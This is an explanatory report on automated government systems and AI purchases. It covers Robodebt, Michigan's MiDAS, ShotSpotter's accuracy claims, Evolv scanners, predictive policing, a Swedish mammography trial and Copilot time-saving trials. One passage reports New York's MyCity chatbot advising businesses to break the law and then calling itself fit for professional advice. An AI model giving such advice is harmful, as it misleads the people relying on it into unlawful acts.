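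Fujitsu's assurances probably explain a lot about the early years, when Horizon was new and few people at the Post Office understood it, but they explain less about each year after that. By 2013 the Post Office had its own lawyer's warning and years of complaints from people it had trusted to handle cash. It also had its own reason not to investigate, because admitting that Horizon made mistakes would have cast doubt on every conviction that relied on it. Its managers fit MacKenzie's certainty trough well, since they were committed to a system whose faults other people were logging.

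### MiDAS: fraud findings that nobody checked

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Newspapers have put its cost at $47 million to $52 million. According to the University of Michigan (2024), the state wanted it to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue.

MiDAS looked for mismatches in people's records and decided on its own whether they had committed fraud. In a federal lawsuit, Cahoo v. SAS Analytics, claimants alleged that it spread the pay an employer reported for a quarter evenly across the weeks, so someone who worked for six weeks and then lost the job would seem to have been earning while on benefits. They also alleged that MiDAS sent its questions to online accounts that many people no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as fraud. The agency ran MiDAS on old claims too, some dating back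 to 2007.

Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that Michigan's unemployment fraud system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, and that an initial state review found 93% of the cases it examined were wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* says the 93% applies to findings made without human review, and that the state had by then confirmed more than 20,000 false findings. If those were 93% of the cases reviewed, the state had looked at about 22,000, fewer than half of the total. The University of Michigan puts the final number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

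The state auditor got almost the same result by looking at appeals. Only 8% ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Appeals alone could exaggerate the problem, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But the state's own review didn't depend on anyone appealing, so the two figures support each other. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so some missed the deadline to appeal.

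Officials could have caught an error rate this high in a morning by comparing a few findings with the claimants' payslips. If 93% of findings are wrong, a random sample of ten would contain about nine mistakes on average.

Michigan's unemployment agency took money from people's wages and tax refunds without due process, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). The claimants sued in 2015. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million and that a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The state also admitted that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, and that it had made matters worse by automatically imposing large fines.

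Michigan hired outside contractors to build MiDAS, but the auditor and the settlement dealt with the agency's actions, not its suppliers' promises. The contractors may have oversold the system, and if they wrote the rule that spread people's pay, they share the blame for it. But even extreme overselling wouldn't explain why the agency chose to fine people before anyone had opened their files, or why it failed to notify them properly.

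### Robodebt: a government misleads itself

Robodebt was mainly a government decision. Officials in Australia's Department of Human Services devised it in late 2014 to recover overpaid benefits, and no vendor had to persuade them. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, describes how the department divided a person's annual pay, taken from tax office records, by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the system treated the difference as hidden income and asked the person to prove otherwise.

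Suppose a shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and spends the other half on benefits with no other income, and reports all of this correctly. The tax office has a record of A$26,000 for the year. The system divides that by 26, which gives an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits. The worker then gets a demand to repay benefits for all 13, sometimes many years later. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady wages, but people on benefits often have irregular work.

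The law required officials to assess people's income fortnight by fortnight, so averaging was illegal as well as inaccurate. Human Services could have learned this without an outside expert. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had legal advice in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, and it warned Human Services that the plan would require legislation. The social services minister, Scott Morrison, was also briefed in February 2015 that legislation would be needed.

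The submission that went to a cabinet committee the following month said the opposite and did not mention averaging. Ministers approved it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a Human Services manager had intentionally misled the Social Services officials preparing the submission. It also found that in 2017 a senior Social Services official misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. In April that year, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The department kept using it until the government's chief legal adviser disagreed in September 2019.

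The Commission decided that there was not enough admissible evidence to prosecute either of these officials. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. Morrison said he had relied on his department and that its "advice and warranties" were wrong, according to AAP News' *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*. A minister approving a submission has the same difficulty as a county approving a bid, because the people who wrote it know more about its weaknesses.

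Politics is much of the reason those weaknesses went unexamined. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records the finding that public servants went to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Human Services had projected savings of about A$1 billion from 866,857 checks, or roughly A$1,150 a check. Averaging made so many checks possible because the department no longer had to find out what each person had earned in each fortnight. Accurate checks would have taken far more staff time and eliminated much of the saving.

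### The review that PwC never handed over

A consultancy took part in Robodebt, but only after the scheme was in trouble. In January 2017, as the press reported many complaints about false debts, the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, called PwC. The department agreed to pay the firm A$853,859, plus tax, to review the compliance process, and the contract required a final report. The review's scope did not include the accuracy of income averaging. One official said he was buying "arms, legs and brains" more than outputs.

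By March, the department was falling well short of its savings targets. A deputy secretary, Malisa Golightly, supervised the work closely and asked PwC for many changes to a presentation for the minister. In April, she suggested adding that an online system "was and still is the way to go", if that was PwC's view. A PwC partner agreed 13 minutes later. It may well have been PwC's view, since its draft report also called the policy's intent sound. But another partner was worried and asked colleagues how far they were selling Golightly's message rather than presenting their own analysis.

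PwC presented to the minister on 22 May. At about the same time, the department gave it a second contract, to help implement the changes. PwC had also drafted a 106-page report, which one partner called a "non-report" because the department had insisted on a different title. In the draft, PwC said that the rollout needed a redesign and that the department would have to revise its savings forecast. PwC never delivered a final version, but it sent its last invoice in June and the department paid in full.

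InDaily's *Nod and a wink to bury negative robodebt report* (2023) reports that Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), told a PwC partner that his evidence about the missing report "challenges credulity". She concluded that the report was far more critical than the presentation, and inferred that Campbell had stopped it to protect the department's reputation and her own.

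The National Anti-Corruption Commission re-examined this in 2026 and disagreed on both points. It thought that the presentation was just as damning and that Golightly had probably made the decision without Campbell. Golightly had died, so she could not give her own account, and neither the department nor PwC has a written record of the reason for the decision. The Commission concluded that officials feared a leak or a freedom-of-information request, whereas cabinet secrecy protected the presentation.

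According to the Commission, PwC told the minister the bad news and helped keep it from the public. It is unclear whether the final report would have stopped Robodebt, because nobody had hired PwC to examine the averaging that made the debts false and unlawful. The case resembles the use of consultants as cover that researchers have described in English hospitals. The pressure on PwC came from the client, and the firm gave way while more work was on offer.

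Human Services and the Post Office also preferred not to have an honest written assessment, because they knew it might become public. An official who reads only the reviews a public body has released will therefore tend to see the favourable ones.

### What carries over to AI

Robodebt's flaw was the same for everyone with irregular earnings, so one worked example on paper was enough to expose it. The Royal Commission recommended that departments open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, which would work well for a rule like Robodebt's income averaging. A current language model would probably also find the problem in seconds if an official gave it the rule and asked what could go wrong. But government lawyers had already raised the problem in 2014, and Human Services went ahead with the scheme.

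Publishing the algorithm helps much less with a tool that runs on a language model. An expert can't read the model's billions of numbers to find out which benefit letters it will get wrong, so the office still has to test it on past cases. The Royal Commission's proposal for a body that audits automated decisions is more useful here, as long as the auditors can test the system rather than just read about it.

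Horizon is a closer match for modern AI because most of its figures were right and the faults appeared at particular branches on particular days. As with the fraud detector advertised as 95% accurate, such software can be right almost every time even when most of the people it flags are innocent. If 10,000 branches close their accounts every month and one statement in 2,000 wrongly shows a shortfall, the software is right 99.95% of the time but produces 60 false shortfalls a year, which could easily outnumber the real thefts.

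Errors that vary from case to case are also hard for victims to recognise. A sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall saw only their own branch and could easily conclude that they had miscounted. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see that the same thing was happening elsewhere. Someone who gets a wrong benefit letter from an AI tool will be in the same position, so the office needs to collect complaints in one place and look for patterns, or each complaint will look like one claimant's confusion.

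AI makes this harder in one respect. Fujitsu could correct a bug, and it would usually stay corrected. A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its vendor may replace it with a version that makes fewer but different mistakes. To investigate a complaint, the office needs a record of the input, the output and the model version. It also needs to repeat its tests after each update, because the earlier results came from a version it no longer uses.

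Michigan's mistake was to have nobody checking MiDAS's decisions. Human review would have worked well there, because a reviewer who found nine mistakes in the first ten files would have stopped the system. With a tool that is right 98% of the time, however, a reviewer may approve dozens of letters before finding a mistake, and may be skimming by then. An office can test its reviewers by slipping in a few letters with known errors and counting how many they catch. Reviewers also need evidence that the tool didn't supply. An officer who checked a Robodebt demand against the averaged income it was based on would have approved it.

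The figures on cost overruns apply only partly to AI. An office with a monthly subscription to an AI assistant can cancel it, so it risks little more than the subscription fee. But an office that connects an AI agent to its payment system is running an ordinary IT project, with parts that depend on each other, and the connection may cost far more than the AI. The problem is likely to be worse with older systems, and Hoskins reports that an estimated 28% of UK government systems depend on unacceptably outdated technology.

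## How have AI products performed against their sales claims?

The Post Office's Horizon system had been running for twenty years when the High Court examined its fault records. Auditors, regulators and reporters have examined some AI products much sooner after their launch. For a handful of these products, mostly in American cities, officials can now compare the seller's promises with measurements made by someone else.

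### ShotSpotter and the 97% claim

ShotSpotter detects gunfire using microphones placed around a neighbourhood. The microphones pick up loud bangs, and software discards those that are clearly not gunfire and works out where the rest came from. An employee of its maker, SoundThinking (formerly also called ShotSpotter), then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. SoundThinking (2024) says more than 170 police departments use the system.

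On its website, ShotSpotter claimed a "97% accuracy rate, including a 0.5% false positive rate" across all its customers and said a data firm had independently confirmed it. ShotSpotter had commissioned that check from the firm, Edgeworth Analytics. *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) describes where the number comes from.

Between 2019 and 2021, ShotSpotter sent its customers 672,496 alerts. Police departments could report suspected mistakes, and ShotSpotter then decided whether they were mistakes. It counted four kinds of error: alerts when nobody had fired, gunfire the system detected but did not report, gunfire it never detected, and locations more than 25 metres out. ShotSpotter treated an alert as correct if nobody complained about it. Edgeworth checked these records and recalculated the accuracy rate as 97.69%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.36%.

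Edgeworth recognized that customers who rarely report errors would inflate the accuracy rate. It tested this first by removing the customers that reported least, and then by assuming they had reported errors as often as a customer at the 10th percentile. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point in each test. But the tests only compare customers that report very few errors with customers that report slightly more, so they can't reveal a problem if police everywhere seldom report errors. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) used the same method and found 97.63% accuracy for 2022.

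ShotSpotter's earlier guarantee was 80%. Paul Greene, a forensic analyst at the company, testified at an attempted murder trial that the guarantee was "put together by our sales and marketing department, not our engineers", because customers needed a number, according to the San Francisco Examiner's *Courtroom testimony reveals accuracy of SF gunshot sensors a ‘marketing’ ploy* (2017). The company's chief executive, Ralph Clark, replied that the 80% was a kind of subscription warranty and that the system usually did far better. Greene's testimony is about the old guarantee and doesn't show that marketing staff made up the 97%.

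### What police found when they arrived

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the city's Office of Inspector General, which investigates Chicago's own departments, covers 50,176 alerts that police answered between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. The share rises to 10.9% if the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome are left out. The count was fairly generous, since it included every homicide, with or without a gun.

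Chicago had bought the system for $33 million over three years by piggybacking on Louisville's contract. It extended the deal in December 2020, eight months before the inspector general published these figures. WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts 'Rarely' Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime* reported that, when the figures came out, the inspector general said that if police were to keep investing in the technology, they "should be able to demonstrate the benefit".

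New York City's elected auditor, the Comptroller, got similar results in 2024. The *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* shows that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings in sampled months of 2022 and 2023. ShotSpotter still met its contract target of 90% in almost every borough, because the target mainly measured whether it missed shootings. Brooklyn Defender Services, whose lawyers represent people accused of crimes, analysed police data from 2015 to 2024 and found that officers confirmed about 17% of alerts.

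SoundThinking called the audit "gravely flawed". The company's main argument is that "the absence of evidence of a shooting isn't evidence of absence". Revolvers don't eject their shell casings, some shooters pick theirs up, victims leave and witnesses refuse to talk. The company also cited a 2018 police estimate that people don't report 75–80% of shootings to 911. It sent recordings with its letter of unconfirmed alerts that it said anyone could recognise as gunfire. If they are gunfire, some unconfirmed alerts were real, but the company chose the recordings, so they don't show how many. Independent listeners could give a better estimate by judging a random sample.

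### How a system can have few reported errors and still find little

Both sides' numbers can be correct. In June 2023, New York police answered 940 ShotSpotter alerts. They couldn't confirm 771 as shootings and judged another 47 unfounded, which leaves 122, or 13%. An officer who finds an empty street has no error to report, because a gunman may have been there five minutes earlier. Suppose the police had therefore reported none of the 771 and about half of the 47, say 24. By the seller's method, false alarms would have reduced accuracy for the month only to

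$$1 - \frac{24}{940} = 97.4\%$$

More generally, if a system sends $A$ alerts, of which $F$ are false, and customers report a share $r$ of the false ones, then, leaving aside missed and misplaced shots,

$$\text{reported accuracy} = 1 - \frac{rF}{A}$$

The seller publishes the result, but a buyer needs to know $F$. The table compares three imaginary detectors that each send 1,000 alerts.

| False alerts | Share of them that customers report | Reported accuracy | Share of real shootings where police find evidence | Alerts that lead to evidence |
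|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 97.5% | 13.3% | 130 |
| 250 | 10% | 97.5% | 17.3% | 130 |
| 500 | 5% | 97.5% | 26% | 130 |

An excellent gunshot detector and one that is wrong half the time could have the same reported accuracy and lead police to evidence equally often. So neither ShotSpotter's 97% reported accuracy nor its 13% rate of leading police to evidence shows how accurate it is. A city could find out by firing blanks and setting off fireworks at times the company's reviewers don't know about, then counting how many of each they report as gunshots.

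Even a perfect detector may be a poor purchase if officers rarely find anything when they respond. In New York, officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert and 20 minutes on each unfounded one, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. That came to about 427 hours in June 2023 alone. The police should weigh those hours against the evidence and the wounded people they would not otherwise have found in time, though these benefits are much harder to measure.

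SoundThinking has also been inconsistent about what ShotSpotter is for. The ShotSpotter blog cites studies that found a 30% fall in gun assaults in parts of St. Louis County and a 46% fall in violent crime in Cincinnati. But when the campaign group Campaign Zero argued that ShotSpotter doesn't reduce gun violence, SoundThinking answered "Wrong expectation" in its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024). The Chicago inspector general cites a study of 68 large metropolitan counties that found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests.

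SoundThinking promised on its website that ShotSpotter would help police respond to more gunfire, arrive faster and find more evidence. In *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*, a University of Michigan brief, Blake (2026) checked these promises against evidence from Detroit and concluded that the system failed on all three. The brief cites research that found no meaningful effect on response times in the city. In New York, the comptroller refused to register a renewal of the city's ShotSpotter contract (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*). His main objection was that the extension broke procurement rules, but he also complained that the contract rewarded over-reporting and carried no penalty for false alerts. SoundThinking has called the charge that it isn't liable for false alerts "absolutely false".

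### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and other venues. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*, the company advertised that the scanners used AI to spot weapons and ignore harmless items such as laptops and water bottles, and that they could cut staffing costs by 70%.

In November 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons. Evolv had insisted that it sold "weapons detection" and not metal detectors. In its complaint, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the agency called this "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal. In 2022 a pupil was stabbed at a school with a knife that the scanners had missed. The next year, according to Government Technology, Evolv introduced a more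 sensitive setting to catch more knives, but said it would still miss some, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. Needing more staff would conflict with the promised cut in staffing.

More than 800 schools in 40 states had installed Evolv's scanners. Under its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Evolv may no longer make unsupported claims about them, and schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel. Evolv replied that the case was about its past marketing language and that the agency had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology. No court tested the complaint's allegations, and the agency did not publish a detection rate that schools could use to compare the scanners with ordinary metal detectors.

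Many schools kept their Evolv scanners after the FTC action. Hunterbrook Media's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* quotes a school safety director who said, "This is about saving kids." Hunterbrook's investment fund owned Evolv shares when Hunterbrook Media published the story. NYU's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* quotes Rachel Greenstadt, a professor, who thought the gains were real but that there was "still a big gap between the promises and the reality".

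These schools have kept their scanners, but that is only weak evidence that the scanners work, for the same reason that a low number of complaints doesn't prove ShotSpotter is accurate. Staff see every weapon a scanner catches, but they learn about a missed knife only if somebody finds or uses it.

### Predicted crimes in Plainfield, New Jersey

Geolitica, which was called PredPol until 2021, sold police software that predicted where and when certain crimes were most likely to happen. Its website carried a testimonial in which a sergeant in Plainfield, New Jersey, wrote "I love our successes" and described a restaurant robbery ten feet from a predicted spot.

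The Markup, an American non-profit newsroom that investigates technology, compared Plainfield's crime predictions with the city's crime reports in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). Of the 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type in the predicted place and police shift, a success rate below half a percent.

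The reporters tested the software leniently. Geolitica's prediction boxes were about 500 feet square, but The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that the reporters used 600-foot boxes in case an address was slightly off. They also left out the 129 boxes that officers had visited, because Geolitica argued that a patrol could prevent the predicted crime.

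The success rate looks worse than it is because the software made about 80 predictions a day, while Plainfield had little more than one reported crime a day of the relevant types, 336 in all. If the software had forecast each of those crimes exactly once, only 1.4% of its predictions would have been right. It anticipated only 34 of the 336, or 10%, which is a more useful measure. A police chief would need to compare that with a free alternative, such as a map of last year's crimes, because reported crimes tend to cluster in the same few places. In Elgin, Illinois, the police chief wrote that many officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions.

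Geolitica warned the Elgin department that its software "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime" only after the department had bought it and complained. Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year, and officials there said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols. The test therefore measures how accurate the forecasts were, but not whether patrols based on them would have prevented crimes.

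Geolitica did not respond to the findings and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the code that predicted crimes.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City's government both bought and advertised its MyCity chatbot. It launched the bot in autumn 2023, using Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions, and promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

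In March 2024 reporters asked the city's chatbot ordinary questions about the law. According to their investigation, reprinted as The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), the bot said that restaurants could refuse cash, employers could take workers' tips and landlords could lock out tenants. All three answers were wrong. The bot correctly told one reporter whether landlords must accept housing vouchers, but when ten colleagues asked the same question, it told all ten no. Microsoft declined to comment. The city said that the bot was a pilot and had already given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers".

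At a panel that month, before the story appeared, New York City's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, said the city's AI chatbot had "garnered trust", according to a recording described in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). A co-founder of Nuvalence, a company that worked on the bot, recalled that Kim's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?" After the story, the city added a warning not to treat the bot's answers as legal or professional advice. Reporters then asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it answered yes.

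By late 2025, New York City was claiming that its chatbot was over 95% accurate. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) disputes this. Auditors found that the city's technology office had divided by the number of recorded prompts instead of the number of questions people had asked. Using the number of questions, they calculated that accuracy was between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office had also left out answers it classed as having "room for improvement".

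The auditors and the technology office disagreed about user feedback in the same way. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of the feedback was negative. The technology office put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses, or roughly 50 out of 2,200. Like ShotSpotter, the office had counted everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure probably overstates dissatisfaction, because annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating.

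The bot still gave inconsistent answers. It told the auditors that it had no information about business trash disposal, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It also failed to answer a question about summer camp written in broken English, but answered when they put the words in the usual order, so people with limited English may have got worse service.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called New York City's chatbot "functionally unusable" and a waste of about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A member of his transition team had read the reporters' stories and suggested cutting the chatbot.

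### A claim that held up: breast screening in Sweden

Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, examines mammograms, the X-ray images used to look for breast cancer. ScreenPoint sells it as a way to find more cancers with less work for radiologists. Sweden's public screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to one in which Transpara scored each image for risk. Two radiologists then read the highest-risk images, and one read the rest.

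Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the results in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025. Radiologists using Transpara found 338 cancers, 29% more than the 262 found in the other group, which was almost the same size. They did this with 44% fewer readings. The rate of false alarms was similar, at 1.5% of women in the Transpara group and 1.4% in the other.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always an improvement. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and were often missed at the previous one. In The Lancet in 2026, they reported 82 in the Transpara group and 93 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the standard they had set in advance for being no worse than two human readers.

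The trial took place in one region of Sweden in 2021 and 2022, with fairly experienced radiologists, so another country can't assume the same gains. But it supports ScreenPoint's claim far better than the available evidence supports the claims for the four American products, because it had a comparison group and counted missed cancers. Misses are easier to count in cancer screening than in gunshot detection, since missed cancers are usually found eventually, while nobody can go back to an empty street and establish whether there was a gunshot.

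### Why published failures are a biased sample

Four disappointing products and one success don't mean that 80% of government AI fails, because reporters look into a tool when someone complains and seldom write about a chatbot that gives correct advice about tips. Suppose governments buy 1,000 AI tools and 100 of them fail badly. If reporters and auditors write about half of the failures and one in fifty of the tools that work, they publish 50 failures and 18 successes. Nearly three-quarters of the published cases are then failures, although the true rate is 10%.

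The American cases also come disproportionately from policing, where defence lawyers and civil rights groups have reasons to challenge the technology. Office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot are far more common, but their sellers mostly promise that the products save time, which has to be measured differently.

Other failures never become public. The Markup asked 38 police departments for records of where officers had patrolled, and only Plainfield's were good enough to test the predictions. The other departments may have had better or worse results, but outsiders can't tell. Brochures mostly describe successes, while newspapers mostly report failures, and an official who reads both still won't know the failure rate. Measuring it would require testing a random sample of purchases.

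These products are also much weaker than what vendors sell now. Geolitica made its Plainfield predictions in 2018, and the MyCity chatbot dates from 2023. A current model with access to the city's web pages would probably answer the questions about cash and housing vouchers correctly, so the chatbot's failure is a poor reason to reject a new one. But a city still needs to test a better model. New York's lawyers could have written a hundred questions with known answers in a few days and tested the chatbot on them before its release, and they could do the same with its successor.

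New York's council tried to set up regular checks in 2025 by passing a law requiring an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to examine the tools city agencies use, assess their risks and handle complaints. According to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), the office was due by June 2026 and the budget included $1.4 million for six staff. In July there was no sign that the office existed, and the transport department was expanding its pilot of AI traffic sensors.

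## How do promised gains compare with measured ones?

Microsoft 365 Copilot adds a language model to Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, where it drafts documents, summarises meetings and answers questions about a user's files. Its main selling point is that it saves time, which is hard to check because nobody can see how long an email would have taken without it. British and Australian officials have tried to measure the savings in trials that gave thousands of staff a licence in 2024 and 2025.

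### The trial behind the 26 minutes

The government got its "26 minutes a day" by asking users to guess, as some MPs had suspected. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a three-month trial with 20,000 staff in 12 British public bodies, starting at the end of September 2024. Towards the end, a survey asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with answers in bands from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the middle of each band, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and averaged the answers. The resulting 26 minutes a day comes to 13 days over a working year.

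Counting the top band as 60 minutes was cautious. A bigger problem is that the survey appears to have underrepresented people who weren't using Copilot. Only 2% of the 7,115 respondents had never used it, but Microsoft's usage records show that about a fifth of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. If the respondents were typical of active users and everyone else saved nothing, the average saving across all licence holders was about 21 minutes.

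The Government Digital Service's Copilot trial had no comparison group, and nobody timed any work. The service acknowledged that the time savings were self-reported and that it couldn't tell how people had spent the time they saved. Still, 82% of users didn't want to go back to working without Copilot, which suggests they found it of some use.

The 26-minute figure spread further than its caveats. A minister told MPs that the experiment had used "a robust methodology" and called its findings "eye-opening" (UK Parliament, 2025). Microsoft converted the 26 minutes to nearly two weeks a year per person and described this as a significant productivity boost "when scaled across the public workforce".

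### What the business department found

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 bodies, did its own, more thorough evaluation, reported in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For one week, 300 of these people kept a diary of every task they did with Copilot, recording how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without help.

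The diary also asked participants whether they had used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task at all without a licence. If they answered no to either question, the department counted the time as lost instead of saved. This made a large difference for some tasks.

| Task | Hours saved, as first reported | Hours saved after counting unused results and extra tasks |
|---|---|---|
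| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Across all the uses in the diaries, the correction cuts the average saving from about an hour to a little under half an hour. The diarists each used Copilot nearly five times a week, so by their own account they saved roughly 25 minutes a day. The department's evaluation is therefore much closer to the 26-minute figure than its reputation for contradicting that figure suggests. But 82% of the diaries came from volunteers, and most licence holders didn't return one.

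To check the diaries, the department watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised two reports in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 minutes for the others, and their summaries were more accurate. Emails took about the same time either way. Copilot users made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others' scored 5. In Excel, Copilot users took 25 minutes instead of 20 and were less accurate, although the diarists had reported that Copilot saved them more than half an hour on each data analysis task.

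Only two or three people did each task with or without Copilot, so one good analyst could have changed the result. The evaluation is still useful because it shows that people can feel faster at a task when they are measurably slower.

The department found no robust evidence that the saved time had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed an improvement. Measuring productivity was not a key aim, and the department collected little data on it, so these findings don't show that productivity stayed the same.

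### Comparing users with non-users

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 staff who had Copilot with 2,535 similar staff who didn't. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system, asked both groups how much time they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and looking for information. This is better than asking people how much time they saved, because they don't have to imagine a day without Copilot.

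Before adjustment, Copilot users spent 10 minutes less than the others. Adjusting for grade, age, type of job and similar characteristics barely changed this. Also adjusting for interest in AI raised the difference to 19 minutes, which became the headline result. The department says this is because people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, so the simple comparison understates the benefit.

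That may be true, but the survey asked about interest in AI after people had used Copilot for months. A good experience with Copilot could have made them more interested, in which case the adjustment compares the wrong people. The department chose its main model in advance, so it didn't pick the larger number after seeing the results, and it mentions this weakness. The 10-minute figure is still about as defensible as the 19-minute one.

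The 19 minutes is an average across eight tasks, not a total for the day. The estimates range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information, and they add up to 155. By these estimates, someone who did all eight tasks every day would save more than two and a half hours, including 19 minutes on scheduling meetings. In the business department's diaries, however, scheduling took longer with Copilot. People seem to misjudge how long they spend on tasks as well as how much time they save.

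### What Australian officials expected

Australia tested Copilot earlier and with fewer staff. In the first half of 2024, the Digital Transformation Agency offered it to more than 7,600 staff for over A$1.2 million, according to Information Age's *Govt flags challenges of Microsoft Copilot AI trial*. Workers reported saving around an hour a day on some tasks. The Decoder's *Australian government pilots Microsoft Copilot with mixed results* notes that more than 2,000 participants gave feedback, but some questions got only a few hundred answers.

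Supporters and critics of Copilot could both quote the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024). On the day it came out, Puthucode, Microsoft's head of public-sector business in the region, wrote in *Microsoft 365 Copilot delivers productivity gains with Australian public servants* that it showed "significant productivity gains". iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* quoted the evaluation's statement that users remained positive but that "their initial expectations of Copilot were unmet". Users' enthusiasm had fallen for every activity they had hoped Copilot would help with.

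The Australian Treasury ran a separate evaluation of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 218 staff over 14 weeks. Beforehand, 75% expected it to be useful for some of their work and 6% expected little or no use, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government*. Afterwards, 59% had found little or no use for it. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) reports that most participants used it no more than two or three times a week, and that some gave up because they had expected too much.

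Treasury staff compared Copilot with AI products they had used elsewhere and found it worse, partly because of the Treasury's own security restrictions. Some of the expectations behind their disappointment may therefore have come from using a better chatbot at home, and not only from Microsoft's marketing.

The Treasury also calculated that a mid-level official would need to move only 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover the cost of a Copilot licence. That is a tenth of what a saving of 26 minutes a day would provide, so an official could reasonably be disappointed by Copilot and still renew it.

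### Why saved minutes can disappear

Suppose a civil servant estimates that a ministerial briefing that used to take her three hours now takes two with AI, so she reports saving an hour. Timing her might have shown a saving of only 40 minutes, because she forgot the time she spent checking figures and rewriting a paragraph that sounded wrong. The briefing then waits four days for a lawyer and two for a director. The minister gets it on the same day as before, and the department produces the same number of briefings.

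Officials may still use the time they save well. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of those who saved time put it into other work, and around 60% used some of it to improve quality or plan ahead. Some staff at the business department took a lunchtime walk. A count of briefings or closed cases will miss most of these benefits.

Copilot can also take up other people's time. If it makes it easy for an official to write a longer briefing, and five colleagues each spend eight more minutes reading it, the 40 minutes she saved are gone. But a good meeting summary may let an absent colleague act a week sooner, and nobody's survey answer will include that benefit.

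The saving is most likely to increase output when one person does most of a job, similar jobs are waiting, and the AI helps with the slow part. An office with a backlog of letters meets these conditions better than a policy team does.

### From 26 minutes to a national figure

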